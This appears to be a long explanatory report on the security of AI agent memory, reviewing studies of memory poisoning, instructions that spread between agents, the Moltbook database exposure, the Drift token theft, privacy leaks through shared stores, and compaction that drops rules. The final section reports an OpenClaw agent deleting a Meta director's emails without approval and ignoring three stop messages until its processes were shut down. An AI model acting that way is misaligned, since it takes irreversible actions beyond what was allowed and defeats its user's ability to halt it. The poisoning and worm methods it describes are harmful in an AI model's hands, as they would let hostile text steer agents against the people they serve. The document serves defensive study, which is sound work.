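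Wang and colleagues had a reason to stress this weakness, since they were introducing an attack designed to survive extraction and rewriting. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of attempts. Selective memory therefore makes attacks harder but is not a dependable defence. Wang and colleagues also describe workplace assistants that summarise a group chat into one shared memory. Any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence what such an assistant later tells the others.

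### Agents that store and retrieve more

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and measured separately whether they stored an attacker's instruction and whether they later followed it. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent did an ordinary task, such as handling email or running code, with material that contained hostile text. The researchers then used a language model to judge whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, they opened a new session, gave the agent a related request and checked whether its response followed the instruction.

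The cases fall into six classes of attack.

| What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed later, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed later, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A request that takes effect after a routine reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| A claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
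| A false fact with no request attached | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| A false record of an earlier success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A false step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates within each class gives the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. Averaged over the five classes that apply to both agents, this chance is about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes. The two agents' averages in the table differ by a factor of about two for storage and nearly four for later use, so how an agent uses stored entries seems to matter at least as much as how readily it stores them.

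Differences in design may explain this. Hermes has a looser policy on what to keep, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory into the opening instructions of every session, so a false entry is present whether or not the task calls for it. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to exploit.

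This explanation of the results is sensible, but it rests on one model and two agents that differ in other ways. In the email, chat and web cases, the researchers also supplied the hostile text already labelled as untrusted, which a real deployment may not do. Running the same agent with each of the two retrieval methods would test the explanation better.

Filters that look for prompt injection helped only partly. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, caught 67.67% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.44% of the attacks that contained commands or other visible patterns, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. A false statement about which addresses belong to a security test contains no command to detect, so someone has to check whether it is true.

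### One false entry in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) compares different memory software on the same tasks. The tasks come from office work, travel, banking and workplace chat and are arranged in sequences. Each task runs in a fresh context window, with only the retrieved memories carried over. The researchers add hostile text once, to the result of one tool call in the first task, so any effect on later tasks must come through memory.

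"Behavioral reach" is the share of sequences in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one task after the one where it first read the hostile text. "Task-level behavioral reach" is the share of all these later tasks in which it does so. Two other measures are how often the memory system stored the text in some form, even as a fragment, and the share of later tasks in which it retrieved any of it.

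The main test used GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work. The following results are for hostile text that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Attacker's aim carried out, share of later tasks | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
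| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 14.52% |

With A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, a single exposure affected 45.70% of sequences and 21.02% of later tasks. These are the highest figures among the five systems in the table, so they are not typical.

Four of the systems stored the text nearly every time, which makes it less likely that selective memory will filter it out. The exception was Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session. Graphiti stored the text almost as often as A-MEM but retrieved it much less. In one run that the researchers inspected, the stored record contained the hostile text word for word, but the search returned short facts drawn from the session, none of which included it. Someone inspecting that store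 would have found the entry even though it was having no effect on the agent.

The pattern was different for Letta, where only 16.67% of sequences were affected but the attacker's aim appeared in 15.30% of all later tasks. Unless the affected sequences were unusually long, the agent must have carried out the aim in nearly every later task in those sequences. A team that checks only a few sequences could easily miss such a failure.

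The researchers then had another model tune the hostile text to each memory system. The share of sequences affected rose in all five systems, reaching 70.97% for A-MEM and 50.54% for Letta. In three of the five, the tuned text was less likely to make the agent misbehave in the task where it first appeared. For Graphiti, immediate misbehaviour fell from 23% to 4%, while the share of later tasks affected rose from 7.76% to 9.31%. A check made only when the agent reads the text would therefore catch fewer of these attacks.

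A memory that already holds a lot of harmless material gives some protection, because a false entry has to compete with many others for retrieval. When the researchers first loaded about 50 earlier conversations into each system and mixed the four kinds of work, the share of later tasks affected was 4.66% for A-MEM, 5.32% for Memora and zero for Letta. Even so, 45.16% of Memora's sequences were affected at least once, since a long sequence gives a rare event many chances to occur. A security team's memory would usually already hold many entries, so the lower per-task rates are probably the better guide.

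### Harm that stays hidden at first

A study by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. The Regina researcher described it in an article republished by Stuff, a technology magazine. The pair studied four kinds of attack and tracked how the agent behaved over time, not just whether the attack succeeded.

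Some of the attacks, mainly slow drift (small changes that accumulate) and backdoors (which wait for a particular trigger), looked much like normal behaviour until late in the sequence. In some sequences the agent's behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack developed fully. A reviewer who saw the improvement could have closed the case too early. The article gives no rates, so it is evidence that delayed harm occurs but not that it is common.

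Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain why checking a record when it is stored can miss delayed harm. Their paper, *MemPoison*, is separate from the attack of the same name. Its 1,227 test cases have three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, one record is openly false or hostile. At the next, several records are each plausible but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. At the highest, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as a monthly report.

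A check that examines each new record in isolation is most likely to work at the lowest level, where the attack uses a single false record. Gao and colleagues found that such checks greatly reduced these attacks but did not reliably stop the other two kinds. A stricter check would also reject harmless facts that resemble pieces of an attack, such as a new server address, which a security agent ought to remember.

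Without any defence, the ten models tested gave the attacker's intended answer in 55% to 67% of cases. With clean memory, they gave the correct answer in 91% to 97% of cases. GPT-5 had the best score with clean memory and the highest rate of corruption, though its lead on both was small. A more capable model may make better use of both true and false entries in its memory.

### When other agents read the entry

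In a team of agents, *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) distinguishes links that carry messages between agents from links that carry stored information. An agent can write an entry in its private memory, the system can promote it to shared memory, and another agent can later retrieve it, even if the two agents have never exchanged a message. A diagram of the team's topology wouldn't show this route. In a star topology with a shared store, the store directly connects the account agent and the network agent, though a designer may believe the orchestrator separates them.

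An entry can spread this way without being hostile. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), a study by a single independent researcher, tested whether a scoring program's bias could pass from one agent to another through a shared store. An agent wrote four answers to each task, and a program that preferred long answers chose which to save. A new agent, whose own scoring had no such bias, then retrieved the saved answers while working on other tasks.

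Liu used the Wasserstein distance to compare the new agent's scores with those of an agent that read an unbiased store. This distance is the smallest average shift in score that would turn one set of results into the other. On an older DeepSeek model, it was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell to 2.03 when a language model first summarised the stored answers.

The effect did not appear in the two newer models, a later DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities spread in one early run but in none of the 15 controlled runs that followed, though the abstract still gives the early figure. The experiment therefore shows that a store can pass on a bias without an attacker, but a result for one model and one simple trait is not evidence that biases generally spread through agent memory.

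Summarizing can filter out one kind of contamination and preserve another. The summary probably reduced the bias by shortening the answers, since their length carried it. In the results of Dash and colleagues, however, compaction was one of the best routes into lasting memory. A repeated false claim is already short, and the repetition makes it look important enough to keep.

### Instructions that spread themselves

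A planted entry can also contain an instruction to pass it on to other agents. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. Each agent had its own files and could post in a messaging channel such as Slack or Telegram. The attacker could do nothing except place text where an agent would read it.

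The agents in these frameworks start at intervals and read a file of pending tasks. In the tests, one agent read the attacker's message and wrote content derived from it to this file. At the next scheduled start, the software loaded the file and the agent posted a message in the channel. Another agent read that message and repeated the process. The chain reached three agents in each framework, and three agents running on different frameworks, with no human action after the first message.

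Keeping every memory local would not have stopped the spread, because each agent made its own local copy of what it read in the channel and did not have to read another agent's files. When the researchers turned off messaging in one framework, the instruction persisted in the first agent but did not spread. When they turned off only file writing, it still spread but no longer persisted. Turning off both prevented the
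 instruction from spreading or persisting, but the agent could no longer do its normal work.

Zha and Wang describe the danger as a contaminated write, followed by a read that brings the content back to the model, and then a high-risk action. An agent may have permission for all three, so rules that check each action separately can allow the whole sequence. Zha and Wang also call reading more dangerous than writing, because reading is what influences the model's decision. This is a useful correction for designers who restrict only writing. But in their own test with file writing turned off, the instruction disappeared when the session ended, which shows that preventing the write also matters.

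In the tests, a low-privilege agent also passed instructions to an agent that could run commands and use the network, and the second agent carried them out with its own, wider permissions. Keeping the account agent off the firewall therefore gives the security team limited protection if the agent with firewall access trusts the account agent's messages.

The evidence shows that such spread is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Zha and Wang used their own accounts and test systems, and tuned the text to survive summarising. They report rates of 100% on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials. A large outbreak would also involve far more than three agents. The figure of one million agents comes from a 2024 simulation described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). The simulated agents used an older model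 and chatted in random pairs.

The same survey reports another route through files. Researchers gave some agents harmful goals in their starting instructions and turned off the memory tool. Some agents wrote the goals into shared files, where a later agent could adopt them, even if it ran on a different model. A company that wants to know what its agents can remember therefore needs to check the project folder as well as anything labelled "memory."

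### How far one entry reaches

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that private memory limits the scale of an attack, while a shared store or a single summariser for all agents can make many of them fail together. This claim is based on reasoning about the design, not on measurement. None of the tests described here planted the same entry in both private and shared memory with everything else held constant.

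The expected number of tasks affected by a planted entry can be calculated by multiplying each agent's later tasks by the share in which it retrieves the entry and acts on it, then adding the results for all agents that can read the entry. Suppose each of the four agents in the security team carries out 100 tasks after the entry is planted, and the entry affects 20% of the account agent's tasks. If the entry is in that agent's local memory, it affects 20 tasks. If it were in a store that the other three agents also read, and they were equally susceptible, it would affect 80.

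The other agents would probably be less susceptible because their work is different. In *MemoryDojo*'s mixed sequences, one memory served all four kinds of work. The false entry affected tasks outside the attacker's target area less often than tasks within it, and with one of the five systems it affected none outside it. These tests used a single agent, but its changing tasks resemble those of specialists who share a store. If the entry affected only 5% of the other three agents' tasks, the total would be 20 + 3 × 5 = 35. Sharing would then increase the number of affected tasks by 75%, even though four times as many agents could read the entry.

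The total also counts all tasks as equally important. One wrong decision by the agent that controls the firewall could matter more than 20 mislabelled logins. An address wrongly marked as approved is relevant to all three monitoring agents, so this entry might well mislead the other two as effectively as the account agent. An attacker who knows that the store is shared would choose a claim that is relevant to several agents.

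### Why clean-up is hard

Suppose that ten days after the failed login, an employee finds the false approval and deletes it. By then the network agent has read it and recorded that a scan from the address was harmless. The computer agent has closed an alert because of that record, and the orchestrator has written a weekly summary with no open incidents. These later entries remain after the deletion, and none of them mentions the false approval.

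*MemoryDojo* measured something similar within a single agent's memory, separating the entries written at the time of the planting from those written or altered in later sessions. For A-MEM with untuned text, about 60% of the tasks that retrieved any contaminated material retrieved only original entries, 32% retrieved both original and later entries, and 8% retrieved only later ones. Deleting every original entry would therefore have left contaminated material in about 40% of these tasks, compared with 63% for tuned text.

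Copies can also mislead an investigator who tests entries by removing them. Gao and colleagues measure a record's influence by comparing the agent's answers with and without it. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the answer when each of two records is removed alone, and D is the change when both are removed, their measure of interaction is Δ₁ + Δ₂ − D. When a changed answer counts as 1 and an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

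If the two records are copies of the same false claim, however, removing either one changes nothing, because the agent still has the other. The result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed records one at a time would see no effect and might leave both in place. Testing pairs would reveal them, but a store of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, and this test would still miss a claim stored in three copies.

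Restoring an old backup avoids the search but deletes ten days of true records, perhaps in the middle of an incident. It also can't reverse actions agents have already taken outside the store, such as opening a firewall port. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state. They warn that a rollback function can become a new point of attack. An attacker who could trigger a rollback might erase the evidence of a break-in.

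With local memory, the employee would at least know which agent's memory to search. If each agent writes 50 entries a day, ten days of suspect entries come to 500 for one agent and 2,000 for four. Records of where each entry came from, and which entries an agent had read before writing another, could greatly narrow the search. Without them, every conclusion that an agent with access to the store wrote after the false entry was planted is open to doubt. If the agents exchange messages of the kind that Zha and Wang studied, they must also be cleaned together, because any agent that still holds a copy can reinfect the rest.

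Researchers have tested ways to repair poisoned memory less than ways to attack it. *MemSecBench* (2026) includes recovery from a poisoned memory among its five criteria for a thorough test. In the memory contagion study, Liu had a language model rewrite the stored answers to remove their excess length, which eliminated about 90% of the effect on the older model. But Liu knew exactly which trait to remove, while defenders in a real incident would first have to find out what was false.

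### Researchers or real attackers

Researchers, not criminals, have staged most of these attacks. All the success rates given here come from test systems, usually without the monitoring and human review that a careful company would add. Even the three incidents that Dash and colleagues describe as real-world, involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, rest on reports from security researchers. Finding a flaw in a real product is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw to do harm.

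The reply has become harder to maintain for the memory of a single agent in 2026. Yang and colleagues cite two reports as threat intelligence on instructions that persist in memory. In February, Microsoft's security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, on what they call the rise of "AI Recommendation Poisoning". In May, the security company Socket reported on TrapDoor, a campaign to steal cryptocurrency that hit 34 software packages. Both reports concern people with something to gain, but their titles don't show how often a planted memory changed what an agent did.

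The evidence is weaker for attacks that spread from one agent to another. Zha and Wang's chains and the simulation of a million agents both ran entirely in test environments. A company deciding today whether to use shared memory has good evidence that outsiders can plant false entries and that agents will sometimes act on them later. Demonstrations show that attacks can also spread between agents, but there is no reliable estimate of how often this would succeed against a team of agents in real use.

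## The Moltbook exposure and the risks of one central store

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. In late January 2026, anyone who found one key in the website's code could read and change nearly everything in its database, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the security company that investigated it. An attacker usually has to trick an agent into writing a false entry to plant it in an agent's memory, but this access made that unnecessary.

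Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of different people and had no common task, so they were not a team like the four security agents. But they did share a central store, and they read each other's posts in it.

### An open database

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to Reuters' *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (2026). An AI system wrote it. The site kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and the code it sent to every visitor's browser included a Supabase key, which Wiz found within minutes. Supabase designed such keys to be public, but they are safe only if the developer also sets row-level security, which means rules on who may read or change each row of a table. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave any visitor the powers of an administrator.

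The database held about 4.75 million records, including access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. The conversations were unencrypted, and some contained keys to other companies' services, including OpenAI's, which a thief could have used without further access to Moltbook.

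Reuters gave a much lower figure for email addresses, those of "more than 6,000 owners." The two counts are probably compatible, because Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned developer product, and the two groups add up to roughly 35,000.

The count of 1.5 million agents is less reliable. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, or one for every 88 agents, and the site had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had directed his agent to register 1 million users (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the 1.5 million includes those, everyone else had registered about 500,000.

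Visitors could also edit any post, and Wiz confirmed this by changing one. An attacker could have inserted instructions into popular posts for agents to read. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which works on the owner's computer and can open files there, so a successful prompt injection could have reached beyond Moltbook to the owners' computers. Wiz therefore considers the write access a far greater risk than the data leak.

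Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place at 01:00, almost three hours later. The first repair, at 23:29, closed the tables that held tokens and owners' details, but the private messages stayed open until 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that anyone could still edit posts. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44, and Wiz then found more open tables. Someone who checked only whether the tokens were still visible would have judged the site safe at 23:29, an hour and a half before the last repair.

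Fixing a fault quickly does not delete copies of the data that visitors have already made. Neither Wiz nor Reuters reported a theft, and Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. But Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported that the fault let anyone take control of the site's agents. If two researchers found it within days of the launch, others may have too.

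### Stolen keys to separate stores

A larger theft in August 2025 began with Drift, a chat agent that many companies use on their websites. Drift was not a multi-agent system, but it is a useful comparison because its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to customers' other software. Such a token lets one program use an account in another without a password.

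The intruders first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From at least 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. Google found that the theft did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). It knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

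Google's investigators soon found that the damage went beyond Salesforce. In an update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The stolen records contained further keys. One victim, the internet company Cloudflare, searched its stolen data and found 104 tokens for its services, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

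Moltbook kept its records in one place, while Drift's customers kept theirs in hundreds of separate accounts. But a single company held keys to all of those accounts, so separating them gave little protection. The four-agent security team would have the same weakness if each agent had a local memory but the orchestrator could log in to all four memories.

### Why pooled records are a richer target

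Suppose that breaking into any one store takes a thief 40 hours, and that the company's complete records are worth 100 hours of work to the thief. A central store is then worth attacking. If the company instead divides the records equally among ten stores, each store is worth only 10 hours of work, and stealing all the records takes 400 hours.

This calculation assumes that a tenth of the records has a tenth of the value, but records are often worth more together. A thief could learn how to attack a server from the computer agent's list of weaknesses, and who can reach that server from the account agent's login records. The thief could connect these records using the same user names and machine addresses that the orchestrator would use to connect three steps of an attack.

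A pooled store may also contain information that nobody needed to put there. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested how much private information agents pass on during ordinary work. Its 1,000 tasks cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task came with a set of private fields, typically 29, but required only about three of them. An agent booking an appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

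Five models from 2024 attempted the tasks, both as a single agent and as a pair in which a coordinator delegated to a worker. The researchers counted a leak whenever at least one private field appeared where it should not have. The tests produced 4,979 usable comparisons.

| Where private information leaked | Single agent | Pair of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
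| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| At least one of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pairs leaked less often in their final answers than the single agents did, but in 41.7% of the paired runs the answer was clean while the messages or the memory contained a leak. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss. That understates the problem, because 41.7% is a share of all paired runs, including those without a leak. Since 68.9% of the paired runs had a leak somewhere, such a check would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7/68.9).

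Agents also put private information into the requests they sent to tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, though the sample was only 100 tasks per model. When the tool belongs to another company, sending the request takes that information outside the system.

The results only partly support the case against shared memory. Every run that leaked into memory also leaked in the messages or the final answer, so removing the shared memory would not have reduced the number of runs with a leak. The stronger argument is that a stored field remains available to anyone who later reads or steals it, while a message can disappear after the task unless the system logs it, as many systems do.

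"Leak" is also a strong word for what El Yagoubi and colleagues measured, which was unnecessary sharing between agents. They say this is not always a breach. Their definitions are not entirely consistent. In most of the paper, agents may share fields that the task requires, but one table of definitions treats all private fields as off limits for messages and memory. If the scoring followed the stricter rule, the internal rates would include some sharing that the task required.

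The rates also depend heavily on the tasks and the model. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. In the main test, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one, so the attacks can't explain the difference, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to them. Across models, the rate ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. The safest conclusion is that agents often share more than they need to even when nobody is attacking them.

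Filtering only the final answers does not reduce leaks in the messages and memory agents share. In a separate set of tasks, one such filter cut leaks in the answers from 48% to 1% but left those in messages and memory at 31%. A prototype that also removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut these internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed what the prototype removed.

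### Asking an agent for the records

An attacker can steal a store's contents without breaking into it if an agent with access will reveal them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called MEXTRA. Like MINJA, it needs only ordinary questions and targets agents that reuse records of earlier requests as examples.

The attacker asks the agent to output those examples in a way that fits its normal work. A shopping agent, for instance, might type them into a search box. With 30 such requests against a memory of 200 records, the attack obtained 50 different records from an agent that handled medical data and 26 from a shopping agent.

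If an agent had permission to read every user's records, an attacker could retrieve other users' records by questioning it. The row-level rules that Moltbook lacked would not prevent this, because the database would treat the agent's queries as authorized. With a local memory for each user, the attacker's questions could retrieve only the attacker's own records.

Sharing can also expose information when nobody intends to steal it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred settings for crystallography experiments and stores them in a shared set of notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal the member's unpublished work. Access rules could prevent this, but someone must first decide which notes are private.

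### One store, ten stores or ten copies

If each of ten stores has an independent 2% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance that none is breached is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one breach is 18.3%. What a breach exposes depends on whether the stores hold different records or copies of the same ones.

To compare availability, suppose also that each store has a 2% chance of being out of service at the moment an agent needs it.

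| Arrangement | Chance of some breach | Chance of exposing everything | Average share exposed | Chance that a given record is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central store | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten stores with a tenth each | 18.3% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2% | 2% |
| Two full copies | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Ten full copies | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Dividing the records among ten stores does not reduce the average loss. With a 2% chance of a breach at each store, the ten will suffer 10 × 2% = 0.2 breaches a year on average. Each breach exposes a tenth of the records, so the average loss is still 2% of the records a year. The company is more likely to have a breach, but each one exposes fewer records.

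The company should divide the records if they are much more damaging together than apart. If exposing even one customer's file would be a disaster, the central store is better, because it is breached in 2% of years, compared with 18.3% for the divided stores. The central store's actual rate might be higher than 2% because thieves will try harder to get into it, or lower because the company can concentrate its security staff there.

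Splitting the store has a less obvious drawback for a team that has to combine its evidence. To recognise the intruder with the stolen password, the orchestrator needs the records of the login, the archiving and the upload. If these records are in three separate stores, each in service 98% of the time, all three are in service only 0.98³ = 94.1% of the time, so the orchestrator could not match them 5.9% of the time. With one central store, it could not match them 2% of the time.

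Full copies solve the availability problem, but the second copy provides most of the benefit. It reduces the chance that a record is unavailable from 2% to 0.04%, while the chance of exposing everything doubles to about 4%. Eight more copies raise that chance to 18.3% but protect against outages that are already rare.

### Failures with a common cause

The figure of 1 in 10¹⁷ is suspect because it comes from multiplying ten 2% probabilities together, which is valid only if the stores fail independently. Ten stores that run the same software with the same settings have the same faults, so an attacker who learns how to open one can open the others.

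In each incident, one failure exposed data held in many places. The missing rules at Moltbook exposed many tables, so dividing the data into tables did not protect it. In the Drift theft, the stolen tokens gave access to accounts at hundreds of otherwise unconnected companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that, according to Nagli, Wiz had found the same kind of exposure in many other applications written by AI. If a company asks the same AI model to set up all ten of its stores, it may get the same omission in all of them.

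Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that every store is exposed at once. Suppose each of the ten stores still has a 2% annual chance of a breach, but one-tenth of that risk, or 0.2%, comes from a fault that opens all ten together. At least one store is then breached in 16.8% of years, slightly less often than if breaches were independent. But the chance of exposing everything rises from 1 in 10¹⁷ to 1 in 500. That is still lower than the 1 in 50 chance for a central store, but the advantage is much smaller than it would be with independent breaches.

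The same applies to outages. If one-tenth of each copy's 2% downtime comes from a cause that stops every copy, a record is unavailable about 0.23% of the time with two copies and 0.20% with ten. The eight extra copies barely reduce downtime, and the money for them would be better spent on running the second copy with different software in a different place.

If all four security agents run on the same language model, a text that deceives one may well deceive the others. Using different models should help, but less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

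A second model that checks the first has the same difficulty. Bhattarai and Vu argue that an attacker can fool any check based on learned judgement of a text's content, since the attacker controls the content. They conclude that a simple program outside the model should enforce permissions. Their argument shows that such attacks are possible, not that they are common, and they accept that learned checks can make attacks succeed less often. But the argument is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of two models as if they were independent.

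### When some copies lie

The discussion so far has assumed that a copy either works or stops. An attacker who controls a copy can also make it return false records or give different agents different answers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that if up to *f* participants may lie, the honest ones can be sure of reaching agreement only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total. Tolerating one liar therefore requires at least four participants. The proof assumes unsigned messages. Signatures reduce the number needed when every message arrives within a known time, but not when delays have no limit.

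The number comes from counting replies. Suppose an agent asks *n* copies of the store whether an internet address belongs to an approved security test, and all the honest copies hold the same record.

1. Up to *f* copies are under the attacker's control and may not reply at all, so the agent can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies.
2. The missing replies may instead belong to honest copies that were slow. All *f* liars may then be among the copies that answered, which leaves *n* − 2*f* honest answers.
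3. The honest answers outnumber the lies only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

If one of three copies gives false answers, the agent can count on only two replies, which may contradict each other. Adding a fourth copy lets it wait for three replies, at least two of which will come from reliable copies.

Keeping more copies for protection makes a leak more likely, because every copy holds all the records. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being exposed in a year, four copies have a 7.8% chance of exposing everything. Encryption could reduce the damage, but only if the keys are stored elsewhere.

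The protection also depends on how many copies give false answers, since ten copies can tolerate only three. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being taken over, attackers will control four or more about 3 times in 100,000. The common fault, which lets attackers into all ten copies 0.2% of the time, raises that to at least 200 in 100,000. Adding more identical copies would not help, because they would have the same fault.

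Even with no liars among them, the copies will all store the account agent's false claim about the approved test, and an agent that asks all of them will get the same answer from each. To discover the error, it would have to ask someone who knows which tests the company has approved.

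## Summaries that drop safety rules

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, the program that many of Moltbook's agents ran on. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Over about two minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes.

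Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives a figure of hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted deletions.

Yue blamed the size of her inbox. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one triggered compaction, and the summary left her instruction out. This is her own diagnosis, and she doubted part of it because she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she made the request. A summary that recorded only the work in progress could have made clearing the inbox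 look like the task. The lost instruction may explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored later messages telling it to stop.

The incident came up on the main stage at Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair. The researcher Kate Crawford asked there how anyone could make sure that such agents had been rigorously tested (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue had tested her agent, but on an inbox too small to fill the context window, so her test could not have revealed this fault.

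### How compaction loses a rule

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (and have nothing to do with the access tokens stolen from Drift). Compaction usually works as follows:

1. The software counts the tokens in the agent's context. When the count reaches a set limit, often 90% to 95% of the context window, it pauses the task.
2. It sends the history to a language model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary.
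3. It starts a fresh context window containing the summary and, in many systems, the system message, which holds the developers' standing instructions.
4. The agent continues from there without the original history.

In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens. The summary is typically supposed to cover whatever will help the agent continue, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned. A rule such as "Do not delete anything without approval" doesn't fit any of these categories, and if the agent has obeyed it so far, the recent history may contain no trace of it.

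A rule is also harder to recover than most of what a summary omits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, point out that an agent can reread its files to check its progress, but a rule typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

Many rules disappear even when the summary prompt asks for them. Wang and colleagues found this with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a section for constraints and preferences. In one set of tests with this prompt, the model kept 36% of rules that came at the start of a 100,000-token history and 80% of those in the last user message. When the researchers halved the history, the figure for rules at the start rose to 59%. Their explanation is that the model makes more use of text close to the summary request, which comes at the end. Rules that staff give at the beginning of a long job are therefore the most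 likely to be lost.

Repeating a rule made it more likely to survive, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions. This matches the earlier finding that compaction can preserve a planted claim if the attacker repeats it, so a summary may keep a false claim that was repeated ten times and drop a genuine rule that was stated once.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with 460 emails and GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Dash and colleagues used in their poisoning tests. The agent was instructed to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. It had a working delete function and the software had no approval step, so only the instruction prevented it from deleting anything. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

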